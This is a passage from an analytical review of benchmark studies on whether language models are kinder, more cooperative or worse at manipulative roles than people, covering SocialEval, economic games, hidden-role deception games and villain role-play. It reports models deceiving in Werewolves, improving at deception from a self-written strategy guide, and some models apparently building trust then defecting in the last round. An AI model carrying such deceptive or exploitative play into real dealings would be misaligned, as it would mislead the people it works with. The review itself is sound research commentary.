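| Humans | 64.9% | 55.0% | 51.3% |

In the antisocial scripts, six of the 28 models score below this chance level in Chinese and 17 in English. The size of the drop means little for these models, because guesses can't show whether a model tends to avoid manipulation.

The assumption behind the chance level is doubtful, though. A guesser who picks between two lines at every step would reach an ending that takes one choice half the time, and one that takes five choices once in 32 tries. Most guesses would therefore lead to bad endings that come early. The average antisocial script has 4.3 choices of about 2.13 lines each and 1.2 good endings. If every good ending lay at that full depth, a guesser would succeed only about 5% of the time (1.2 / 2.13^4.3), and even the small models would beat chance.

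For the stronger models, allowing for chance makes the gap larger. A standard correction rescales each score so that guessing counts as zero:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

Adjusting for the chance levels in the table increases R1's relative drop from prosocial to antisocial scripts in Chinese from 48% to 68%, and the human drop from 21% to 29%. Antisocial scripts have fewer plot lines, so if anything they should be easier to win by luck. Chance is therefore a reason to distrust the small models' antisocial scores, but it doesn't explain why R1 or Claude-3-opus does badly.

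Llama-3.1-8B scores about three times the chance level in prosocial scripts and no better than chance in antisocial ones, although it is the same weak planner in both. It may simply be picking the friendly line every time. If that line is usually the right one in a prosocial story, the model would often succeed without much planning, but would fail when the goal changes. It would then be hard to tell a prosocial lean from a lack of skill.

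### Weak planning instead of reluctance

Harmful goals give the other characters a reason to resist. When Mara coaches Tom for his interview, they want the same outcome, and a clumsy remark does little damage. To talk him out of applying, she has to hide her aim, guess what he'll believe and stay consistent over several conversations. A model that plans badly would fail more often at harmful goals even if it had no objection to them.

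If that is what happens, better models should show a smaller gap. The published Chinese scores give partial support:

| Recalculated from Chinese scores | Antisocial drop | Antisocial gap, points | Competition drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 24.9 | 44% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61% | 24.5 | 42% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 58% | 27.3 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 29.6 | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48% | 26.3 | 41% |
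| Claude-3-opus | 45% | 24.4 | 42% |

The relative drop in antisocial scripts shrinks from 66% for Llama-3.1-8B to 45% for Claude-3-opus, but the gap in points hardly changes. Claude-3-opus beats Llama-3.1-8B by 16 points in prosocial scripts and by 17 in antisocial ones, so greater ability seems to help about equally in both. In competition, even the relative drop stays about the same. Weak planning probably explains some of the low scores, especially among small models, but something else seems to keep the gap from narrowing.

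Games in which nobody has to play a villain in a realistic story provide better evidence for the capability explanation. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten models play 22 social games against one another, with the rules deciding who won. In one game, Werewolves, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the villagers vote each day on whom to remove. As villagers, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o voted for a werewolf about three quarters of the time. The four smallest models did no better than chance, and the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, voted for a werewolf only 16% of the time, compared with 43% for random voting.

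Across the ten models, ratings in such hidden-role games correlated at about 0.8 with scores on general knowledge tests, which fits the idea that stories about hidden aims are especially hard for weak models. In the economic games, the correlation was close to zero, so general ability doesn't help with every kind of social contest.

Strong models also make mistakes unrelated to kindness. In Chameleon, every player except one knows a secret word, and the players who know it have to show that they do without giving it away. GPT-4o never used the word as its clue, but it named the word in the later discussion in 96% of its games, because it was explaining its suspicions. In a bargaining game, GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half of the tokens, although the player with more tokens wins. It gained tokens each time, but its opponent gained more. An individualist makes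 the same choice in a test of social value orientation, taking the larger sum over the larger lead. Some losses in SocialEval's competition scripts could come from similar confusion about what counts as winning.

He and colleagues also tried giving models advice. GPT-5-mini played ten games of Werewolves against copies of itself, read the records and wrote a strategy guide. With the guide in its prompt, its werewolf team won 67% of games against an unadvised copy, up from 37%. The guide didn't change the model's training, so at least some of its earlier failure in a deceptive role came from a lack of guidance on how to play it. The same method barely changed the deceptive side's results in two other hidden-role games. Because no humans played, the results don't show whether people would find the deceptive roles any easier.

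*SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) took 312 awkward moments from real conversations on a Chinese social networking app and asked eight models to analyse the situation and reply. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 8.04 out of 10 for identifying the other person's motivation, while a human expert scored 5.68. For direct replies, the model scored 5.94 and the expert scored 6.40. The expert was a single graduate student, so the exact margins don't mean much. Still, the aim in these conversations was usually to build a relationship, so a model can evidently understand a situation and respond to it less well than a person even when there's no harmful goal to avoid. This is another reason not to attribute the gap between SocialEval's ability scores and its goal scores to reluctance.

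The models in Huang and colleagues' test were also worst at analysing indirect speech. Their four lowest-scoring situations were euphemism, ambiguity, irony and vagueness. Manipulation relies heavily on indirect speech, which could be one reason models do so badly at induction, though nobody has tested the connection.

### What survives the objections

All 28 models still have a prosocial advantage in both languages. This is weaker evidence than 28 independent findings would be, because the models all played the same scripts, and a few strange stories could lower every model's score. But people played scripts from the same set, and their scores fell much less in induction. Stories that were merely badly written or unusually hard should have lowered people's scores too.

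The antisocial contrast also remains after the reclassification and the correction for chance. In induction, it is far larger than the likely error in the human scores. The models' preference for positive lines supports the same conclusion, though only weakly for R1 and Claude-3-opus.

The evidence that models have more trouble than people with competitive goals is much weaker. It depends on the language and on how negotiation is classified, and the figures for people are very imprecise. The best-supported claim, which is narrower than the paper's, is that in ten stories, models from around the start of 2025 were much worse than people at steering someone into a loss.

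### Newer models

*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, most of them about a year newer, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-max. Two models each wrote one reply as a character in a scene, such as a successful founder meeting a former colleague whose job is at risk. At least three people judged which reply was better and explained why. The set has 5,702 scenes and 17,676 human votes.

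The models still handled situations less well than they understood them. When Wang and colleagues grouped the judges' comments by topic, six of the ten most common topics concerned what the character did, and judges criticised characters especially often for failing to resolve a matter or calm a conflict. Part of this pattern may arise because people comment more readily on behaviour than on a model's account of someone's beliefs. Some models that matched others in science and coding did much worse here, which suggests that progress in those subjects doesn't automatically improve social skill.

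These results fit the capability explanation, but they can't test the prosocial advantage. There were no human players, and the ratings come from contests between models, so they rank the models against one another but can't show whether all of them do worse when interests clash. The scenes also leave out most of what makes SocialEval's antisocial scripts antisocial, because Wang and colleagues filtered out serious crime, illegal acts and major betrayals. They also told the judges to uphold moral boundaries, so a model that played a convincing cheat might well have lost votes for it.

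### What a decisive rerun would need

SocialEval is fairly careful by the standards of its field. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 32.4% included a comparison with people and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Chen and colleagues included a human comparison and tested the significance of the difference between Chinese and English, but not of the prosocial advantage.

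A better test would start with matched stories, like the three versions of Mara's promotion, in which only the goal changes and the characters, length, number of choices and number of good endings stay the same. Bean and colleagues recommend controlling for unrelated tasks that affect a score and measuring the parts of a broad concept separately. Here that would mean reporting negotiation and competition separately, and having a program play every script at random thousands of times to find the true chance level. The existing scripts are public, so anyone could run the random plays now.

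It would also need many more people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, advises choosing the number of human participants by a power calculation, which works out how many are needed to detect a difference of a given size. In Chinese, R1's antisocial gap is 12.6 points larger than the human one. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold, the number of plays in each group is roughly

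N = (2.8 / 0.126)² × 0.93 ≈ 460

where 0.93 is the sum of p(1 − p) over the four groups (people and R1, each in prosocial and antisocial scripts). SocialEval probably had about 80 human plays of antisocial scripts in each language. Matched stories would bring the required number down, and having the same people play many scripts would push it up. The plays would also have to cover far more than 20 antisocial stories.

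The rerun should also distinguish misjudgement from reluctance. At each choice, researchers could ask the model which line would work best if someone else were speaking, and in a separate run have it choose as the character. A model that picked the discouraging line as the most effective, but avoided it when playing Mara, would show reluctance.

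## The view that models are more cooperative and generous than people

Models may be bad at steering someone into a loss, and so score low on SocialEval's antisocial scenarios, because they are generally kinder than people. If so, they should also be kinder when they aren't playing a villain and are just deciding how to treat someone. In a University of Michigan article about an early study of ChatGPT, Wadley concluded that if the chatbot is more altruistic and cooperative than the average person, people could trust it more for negotiation, dispute resolution or caregiving.

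Economic games are a natural test of this view because being kind means giving up points, and researchers have decades of results from people for comparison. If the view is right, most models should cooperate and give more than people do, and a model that is kind in one game should usually be kind in others.

### The early evidence

*A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with tens of thousands of people, mostly students, who had played the same games on a teaching platform. Each chatbot played each role 30 times. In the first round of a five-round prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated 91.7% of the time, GPT-3.5 76.7% and people 45.1%. In the dictator game, GPT-4 offered exactly half every time. Many people kept everything, which neither chatbot ever did. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *A test of AI personalities and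 behavior*, when GPT-4 differed from typical people, it often leaned towards altruism, fairness, empathy and reciprocity.

Mei and colleagues also estimated which objective best explained the chatbots' choices, and found that it was an equal weighting of the player's own payoff and the partner's. This corresponds to a social value orientation angle of 45°, well inside the prosocial range. It is also consistent with the high cooperation rates, since a much smaller weight on the partner's points is enough to favour cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier.

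The chatbots' answers to a personality questionnaire fit this view less well. GPT-4 scored as more agreeable than only 32.4% of people, and GPT-3.5 than 17.2%. Even in this study, both chatbots' generosity depended on the prompt, increasing when it mentioned an observer or asked for an explanation.

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) tested how models respond to bad treatment by having Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They told the models to get as many points as possible in the long run. Llama 2 defected against hostile opponents and switched to cooperation once the opponent cooperated more than about 60 to 70% of the time. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20 to 40% of rounds even with hostile opponents. Fontana and colleagues judged both to be more cooperative than people, and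 especially forgiving when the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 was much less forgiving, cooperating in fewer than 30% of rounds with any opponent that sometimes defected, though it almost always cooperated with one that never did.

These opponents ignore what the player does, so cooperating doesn't make them more likely to cooperate. A player who wants points should notice this and defect, which is roughly what Llama 3 did. The other two models' forgiveness could be kindness or a failure to notice the pattern.

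For Llama 2, a preliminary test points to the second explanation. Against an opponent that always defected, the model learned to defect within about ten rounds. It kept defecting when the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, but when the prompt contained the full history of the game, it gradually returned to cooperating and cooperated fully after round 50. More defections by the opponent should not make a player more cooperative, so Llama 2 had probably lost track of the history. The comparison with people is also indirect, because the human results come from earlier experiments in which people played against each other.

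### Twenty-five models in the same games

Newer models differ from one another far more than these early results suggest. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and recorded 826,990 decisions. Ten of the games measure cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, a shared resource that collapses if players take too much, and a restaurant bill that diners split equally. Most games ran for ten rounds, and the prompt gave the number of rounds. The options had neutral labels such as J and F, which changed at random, so a model couldn't pick the cooperative option by its name or by a habit of choosing one letter.

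The models behaved similarly in games of coordination and competition, but in the cooperation games their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The table lists the rates for a selection of models, along with how often each cooperated after its partner had cooperated or defected in the previous round. The last column is a recalculation, explained below.

| Model | Cooperation rate | After cooperation | After defection | With evenly mixed partners |
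|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 37% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% | 18% |
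| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% | 7% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 2% |

The models didn't all face the same partners. Sixteen models, mostly small, played against each other and against scripted strategies, while the nine larger models played only against the scripts. One script was tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Nearly all the models reciprocate cooperation, so their partners affect their scores. Claude Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72% of the previous rounds, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5's.

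The last column shows what each rate would be if partners had cooperated exactly half the time. With that adjustment, the gap between Opus and Haiku shrinks from 32 points to 12. The adjustment probably goes too far, because tit-for-tat cooperates with players who cooperate, so Opus's own behavior partly explains why its partners cooperated more. Still, the smaller gap weakens Affonso's suggestion that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative. Partners' behavior does not explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, because the model hardly ever cooperated even with partners who had just cooperated.

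Affonso also reports opposite trends at two developers. OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1 Mini) and then 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini), and the even smaller GPT-5 Nano came lowest of all. Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (Gemini 2.5) and 56.8% (Gemini 3). (Affonso writes that GPT-5 Mini "defects 33 times more frequently" than GPT-4o Mini, but 33 is the ratio between the *cooperation* rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, defection roughly doubles, from 50% to 94%.)

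The larger models don't follow either trend. GPT-5.3 cooperated 23.0% of the time, but GPT-5.4 returned to 48.4%, close to GPT-4o Mini's rate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2% of the time, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 35.7%. A new version can apparently raise or lower the rate by 20 points or more.

The developer accounts for about 36% of the variance in cooperation across the 20 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to a rough calculation from the published rates. The rest lies between models from the same company, so the developer seems to play a smaller role than Affonso suggests in calling it the dominant predictor. Part of that 36% reflects the difference in partners, since four of Anthropic's six models played only against the scripts.

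### The last round

A cooperation rate averaged over ten rounds may not show why players cooperate. Early in a game, a player may cooperate so that the partner will do the same in later rounds. In the last round, cooperating can't bring any later reward, so a player who only wants points should defect. If both players expect that, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and so on back to the first, an argument called backward induction. People don't follow it fully, and according to Affonso, they typically still cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round.

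The models showed three patterns. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in every first round and in 56.9% of tenth rounds, with no drop from the ninth. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended at similar levels, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 60.9% to 32.2% in the tenth round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of ninth rounds and in none of the tenth, and GPT-4.1 did almost the same. GPT-5 Nano barely cooperated in any round.

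Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, while the Gemini 3 models build trust and then exploit it. The explanation of Gemini's behavior is convincing, because a drop from 54% to zero in exactly the round where defection becomes safe is unlikely to be an accident. The explanation of Claude's is less certain because, as Affonso concedes, a model that doesn't apply backward induction to these games would behave the same way.

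Claude Opus 4.6, the most cooperative model in the set, was also among the least forgiving. It almost never cooperated with a partner who had just defected, whereas GPT-4o Mini did so 18% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 23%.

### What people do in the same games

Affonso compares the models with a human cooperation rate of about 37%, and 14 of the 25 models exceed it. But the human rate comes from one-shot games, in which people meet a partner once, while the models played the same partner for many rounds. People cooperate more when they expect to play the same partner again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) uses data from an earlier experiment in which people played 100 rounds. Participants cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners kept changing.

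Only six of Affonso's models exceed a human cooperation rate of 56.1%, two of them by less than one percentage point. This comparison is also inexact, because the games differed in length and payoffs.

First rounds are a fairer test because players have no earlier moves by a partner to respond to. Affonso gives first-round cooperation rates for nine models. Seven are above the 45.1% that Mei and colleagues found for people, including all four of the larger Claude models, which are at 100%. The other two, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are at 2.4% and 12.8%. So the larger Claude models appear more cooperative than people whichever benchmark is used, and at least two models appear much less cooperative.

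Gao and Raffo also had five small open models play the game from the human experiment. Falcon, Gemma and Qwen cooperated at least 87% of the time with both fixed and changing partners. People cooperated half as often when partners changed, while Phi's cooperation rate rose from 28% to 50%. These models' choices don't seem to reflect the greater value of cooperating with someone they will meet again.

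Some of this apparent cooperation may be a tendency to pick the first option listed. The models had to answer B for blue or Y for yellow, and B was always both the cooperative option and the one listed first. Qwen answered B in every round, so the results can't show whether it was cooperating or repeating the first letter. Affonso's random labels avoid this problem.

### Dividing money

The dictator game should give a cleaner measure of generosity because it involves no strategy. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of many experiments in which people gave away about 28% on average. Einwiller and colleagues asked eight models to divide sums of money, using ten neutral wordings of the task, and most of the models usually split the money evenly. When Grok, Gemini and Llama departed from an even split, they often gave away more than half. Qwen,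 by contrast, kept more for itself more often than the other models did.

The results also depended on details that should have nothing to do with generosity. Gemini gave away far more when the prompt used "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". Its gifts grew as the sums got larger, while people's tend to shrink. The system prompt, which sets a chatbot's general behaviour before the user's message arrives, also had an effect. Several models, including some from other companies, became more generous with the one DeepSeek uses for its own chatbot, but Claude and DeepSeek stayed close to an even split throughout.

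Models can also differ from people in how their choices are spread, which averages can hide. Ma (2026), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, reports that 36% of people give nothing, 17% give exactly half, 5% give everything and the rest fall in between. Ma had models from 2024 play the game as characters with randomly assigned ages, incomes, jobs and personality types, and most models' choices clustered at nothing and at half. A model that gave half 56% of the time and nothing otherwise would match the human average of 28%, but it would never give any of the other amounts, which nearly half of people choose.

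The characters' effect on generosity varied between models. A higher household income made characters more generous when Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1 played them, but less generous with Phi 3 or Qwen 2.5. Some models also performed poorly on the task. Ma kept only the trials in which a model calculated the final payoffs correctly, which was just 5% of trials for the smaller Qwen model.

### The same model in different games

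Several models appear in more than one of these studies, and their behaviour doesn't carry over from game to game:

- Gemini 2.0 Flash often gave away most of the money in Einwiller and colleagues' dictator games, but it cooperated in only 8.3% of its decisions in Affonso's study.
- Llama 3 70B was also among the models that often gave away more than half, yet it was the toughest player in Fontana and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma.
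- Qwen 2.5 7B kept more money than the other dictators and then "cooperated" in every round of Gao and Raffo's game.

In SocialEval, Llama-3.1-70B strongly preferred positive lines, but the closely related Llama 3.3 70B cooperated only 19.9% of the time in Affonso's games, and did so slightly more often after a betrayal than after cooperation. A model's tendency to choose friendly words seems to be separate from its tendency to give up points.

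Affonso also found, within a single study, that highly cooperative models didn't ask for less when bargaining over how to divide a sum.

The studies used different prompts, which are known to change results. This may explain why their findings differ, but it doesn't show that models have a general disposition. People's choices also vary between situations, as the weak link between social value orientation and cooperation shows. But if a change of game or wording can turn one of the most generous models into one of the least cooperative, a model's score in one game is weak evidence of how kind it will be in another.

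### Paying to punish unfairness

A kind act toward one person can involve harming another. *Are LLMs Socially Adaptive?* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which one player divides 30 points with a second player while a third watches. The third player has 10 points and can spend between 1 and 9 of them, depending on the round, to wipe out the first player's earnings. Doing so leaves both the first and third players worse off, as refusing an unfair offer does in the ultimatum game, but researchers call it altruistic punishment because it upholds fairness at the punisher's own expense.

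Lei and colleagues compared 1,017 people with ten models over 60 rounds:

| Player | Punishment rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.3% |
| **People** | **35.1%** |
| GPT-5 | 32.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.2% |

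Each model played a persona based on the profiles of the human participants, so its choices were not purely its own. It was also prompted to forget that it was an AI and let its decisions reflect its conscientiousness and prosocial values. The instruction to be prosocial evidently didn't determine whether a model punished, since with the same kind of prompt one model punished more than four times in five and another about once in eight.

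Lei and colleagues think that mid-level models enforce fairness rigidly and that stronger ones learn restraint. Their evidence is weak. The rank correlation between general ability and punishment was −0.56, and with only ten models, chance would produce one at least that strong about 9% of the time. The two weakest models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also punished at rates fairly close to people's. The four models that punished most often all came from DeepSeek and Qwen, so the pattern may depend more on the developer than on ability.

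DeepSeek-R1 doesn't seem to be unusually kind or unwilling to cause a loss in general. In about four out of five cases in the punishment game, it paid to take away everything the selfish player had earned. Its cooperation rate in Affonso's games was also unremarkable, at 36.6%. R1's low scores in SocialEval's antisocial scripts may mean that it is unwilling to cause an undeserved loss, or just that it is bad at manipulation.

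The wider comparison also casts doubt on kindness as an explanation for the prosocial advantage. All 28 models in SocialEval have this advantage, but cooperation rates differ enormously between models. Few models appear in both studies, so this isn't a direct test. Still, a disposition that only some models have is unlikely to explain an advantage found in every model tested. Some models are more cooperative than people in some games, so any such claim needs to name the model, its version and the game.

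### Generosity without anything to lose

Unlike people, even the most cooperative models can't spend what they win. A student who gives away half of $10 has $5 less to spend, but Mei and colleagues could not pay the chatbots and instead asked how they would behave.

In an account of human giving described by Niszczota and Antoniou, a dictator weighs the money against the discomfort of breaking the norm of an equal split. The discomfort grows with the size of the departure from the norm and with how strongly the person tends to follow rules. If the money has no value to the player, even a very slight tendency to follow rules produces an exactly equal split, which GPT-4 chose every time. Its choices show that it had picked up the norm, but not how much it would give up to follow it. Grok and Gemini sometimes gave away nearly everything, but that is no better evidence of generosity if the money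 was worth nothing to them.

In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) tried to separate altruism, which means giving up something now for the good of the group, from cooperation that may benefit the cooperator later. In their simulation, 225 copies of a model live in nine city blocks with room for 50 residents each. Residents are happiest in a block that is exactly half full, and they prefer crowded blocks to empty ones.

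Suppose one block has 20 residents who each score 0.80, and another has 30 who each score 0.90. A resident who moves from the emptier block to the fuller one gains 0.08, but the other residents of the two blocks lose 1.36 in total. A resident who moves the other way loses 0.06, and the others gain 1.38 in total. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini mostly prioritised their own scores, though they became more altruistic when residents could post on a shared message board. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 favoured the group even when this lowered their own scores.

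The choice in this simulation separates altruism from long-term self-interest better than most, but what the model gives up is still only a number in the prompt. Each resident was also told to consider both its own score and the group's, so a model that raises the group's score has followed one half of its instructions over the other.

The closest thing a model has to a stake may be a goal someone has given it. Fontana and colleagues told their models to collect as many points as possible, so a model that deliberately gave up points would have sacrificed part of that goal. Llama 3 cooperated almost every time with an opponent that never defected, although defecting would have earned it more. But Llama 3 had no guarantee that this opponent would never retaliate, so caution explains its cooperation just as well as generosity does.

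## The view that safety training keeps models from playing selfish and harmful parts

A model could be no kinder than the average person in its own choices and still be bad at playing someone cruel. Developers use part of post-training, usually called safety training, to teach models to refuse harmful requests and avoid deceiving people. On this view, the training also affects how models play fictional characters, so a model that can describe how a manipulative colleague would behave still plays that colleague too gently or too clumsily. Because the major developers all use some form of safety training, this view could explain why every model in SocialEval has a prosocial advantage, which general kindness could not explain.

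There is fairly good evidence that models play selfish and harmful characters less well than good ones, but much weaker evidence that safety training is the reason.

### Heroes, egoists and villains

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, built a benchmark called Moral RolePlay from scenes in novels. They sorted the characters into four moral levels and tested 18 models, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately:

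| Level | Characters | Share of all characters collected | Mean fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Moral paragons | Virtuous and altruistic | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| 2. Flawed but good | Well-meaning, with faults or questionable methods | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| 3. Egoists | Self-serving and manipulative, but not necessarily malicious | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| 4. Villains | Out to harm others or cause chaos | 2.6% | 2.62 |

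The test uses 800 characters, 200 from each level. Jean Valjean, the reformed convict in *Les Misérables*, is a paragon, and Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel young king in *Game of Thrones*, is a villain. The model receives a character profile and a scene description, and the prompt calls it an expert actor, which makes it clear that this is a performance. The model then continues the scene.

The score measures role-play fidelity, meaning how closely the character's words and actions match the profile. Another language model acts as judge. It lists every moment that is out of character and rates each one from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score is then

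S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × Dₘ + 0.15 × T

where D is the sum of the ratings, Dₘ is the highest single rating and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for the extra chances to make mistakes in a longer scene.

Suppose a character speaks six times and has two lapses, rated 3 and 2. The score is 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1, a little below the average paragon. One more lapse, rated 1, would lower it to 2.6, about the same as the average villain. The gap between paragons and villains is consistent, but it is only about one extra minor lapse per character.

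Most of the fall (0.43 points) comes between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists, with only another 0.09 between the egoists and the villains. The pattern hardly changes when the prompt says "you are" instead of "you are playing" the character. Letting models reason before they write doesn't help either. In seven models that can run with or without reasoning, the average villain score was 2.57 with it and 2.59 without it.

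If training against harm caused the problem, the largest fall might be expected at the last step, where characters start to act out of malice. But manipulation already becomes common among the egoists. "Manipulative" is a listed trait for only six of the 200 flawed-but-good characters, compared with 135 of the egoists and 154 of the villains. Training against deceit could therefore produce a fall at the step to egoists, as could the weakness with indirect speech that Huang and colleagues found.

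### When scheming turns into shouting

A scene from a fantasy novel shows what a low score can look like. Queen Maeve, a master of manipulation, wants to get into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious and paranoid king. She tries to seduce him by changing her shape to look like other women, but he turns her down.

In Claude Opus 4.1's version of the scene, Maeve called Erawan an "arrogant fool" and told him where to find a key, asking little in return. Erawan flew into a rage, shoved her and threatened to send her back in pieces. The judge deducted 16 points. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, wrote a quiet contest in which Maeve probed for weaknesses and Erawan gave little away. The judge deducted 8 points from that version.

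Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages deceptive language more strongly than plain aggression, so the model replaces deception with aggression. In SocialEval, most models did better in conflict than in induction, which offers some support. But Claude's characters in the scene insult, threaten and push each other, so it doesn't show a model that avoids nastiness. An unskilled writer would also produce a shouting match, because it's much easier to write than a seduction in which both people hide what they want.

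The judge's criticism isn't fully convincing either. The judge deducted 4 points from GLM-4.6 because Maeve impersonated Erawan's brother, which it called reckless and slightly out of character, but Maeve also impersonates people in this scene in the novel.

### What the traits show

Moral RolePlay didn't test human actors, who may also play villains worse than heroes, just as people did worse with antisocial goals in SocialEval. It didn't test base models either, so its scores can't show whether models had the same weakness before any safety training.

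The evidence that safety training is the cause is therefore indirect, and the first piece comes from the characters' traits. Yi and colleagues found that characters with negative traits had larger average penalties (3.41) than those with neutral (3.23) or positive traits (3.16). Among villains' traits, "hypocritical" (3.55), "deceitful" (3.54) and "selfish" (3.52) had some of the largest penalties. They conclude that models struggle most with the traits that safety training opposes.

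Other figures in the same paper don't fit this view well. No developer trains models to avoid loyalty, but loyal paragons had an average penalty of 3.43, slightly more than the 3.39 for manipulative villains. Loyal villains had a penalty of 3.74, higher than for any of the traits above. Developers don't train models to avoid ambition either, but ambitious villains had a higher penalty (3.51) than cruel ones (3.33).

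The penalties also rise from the flawed-but-good characters to the egoists for all eight of the common traits found at both levels, including these five:

| Trait | Flawed but good | Egoist |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 3.06 | 3.42 |
| Arrogant | 3.02 | 3.37 |
| Ambitious | 3.03 | 3.33 |
| Resilient | 3.03 | 3.22 |
| Loyal | 3.42 | 3.59 |

Models have more trouble playing a resilient egoist than a resilient good person. Something about egoists as a group must explain this, perhaps their mixed motives, the scenes they appear in or how the judge reads them. Safety training could also be the cause, if it acts on the whole character rather than on particular traits.

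Comparing two villains makes the trait explanation look even weaker. Kate in *East of Eden* and Lilith in *City of Glass* are both malicious, cruel, selfish and manipulative. Yet Kate, who is also cold, has one of the highest penalties (3.70), while Lilith, who is also wise, has one of the lowest (1.89). If a safety-trained model couldn't portray the traits they share, it should have portrayed both characters badly.

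Models may simply be unfamiliar with villains, who make up 2.6% of the characters in the original collection. If the models' training text has a similar mix, they have seen far fewer villains than heroes. Unfamiliarity can't explain the largest fall, however, because egoists are more common in the collection than paragons.

### Which models fall most

Yi and colleagues also argue that the most safety-trained models do especially badly, and single out the Claude models. They don't measure how much safety training any model received, so this relies on Anthropic's reputation. The version that Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) published later gives a score for each model at each level, which makes it possible to calculate how far each one falls:

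| Model | Paragons | Villains | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 3.41 | 2.96 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.10 | 2.79 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.42 | 2.75 | 0.67 |
| o3 | 3.16 | 2.70 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.17 | 2.62 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.20 | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.23 | 2.48 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.26 | 2.41 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-max | 2.83 | 2.33 | 0.50 |
| Average of all 18 | 3.21 | 2.62 | 0.59 |

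Qwen3-max and DeepSeek-V3 have the two lowest villain scores. Qwen3-max scores poorly at every level, so its low villain score is weak evidence of a particular difficulty with villains. DeepSeek-V3 is a better counterexample, because it plays heroes well and its score falls more than any other model's.

The four Claude entries (two models, each with and without reasoning) do fall more on average than the other 14, by 0.72 points compared with 0.56. This fits the safety explanation, but the difference is small, and the four entries come from one developer whose models may have other things in common.

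Another argument is that scores on Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer, barely correlate with how well a model plays villains (about 0.04 across the 18 entries). Yi and colleagues take this as a sign that the skills of a helpful chatbot may conflict with those of a convincing villain. But Arena scores also correlate only weakly with scores for playing paragons (about 0.23, and 18 entries are too few to distinguish that from zero). Being a popular chatbot doesn't seem to have much to do with acting in general.

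### How far to trust the judge

The scores also depend on how well language models can judge acting. In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a more basic skill by showing models two lines of dialogue, naming the first speaker and asking which of several characters had said the second line. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. Most of the dialogue came from the same collection of novels as Moral RolePlay.

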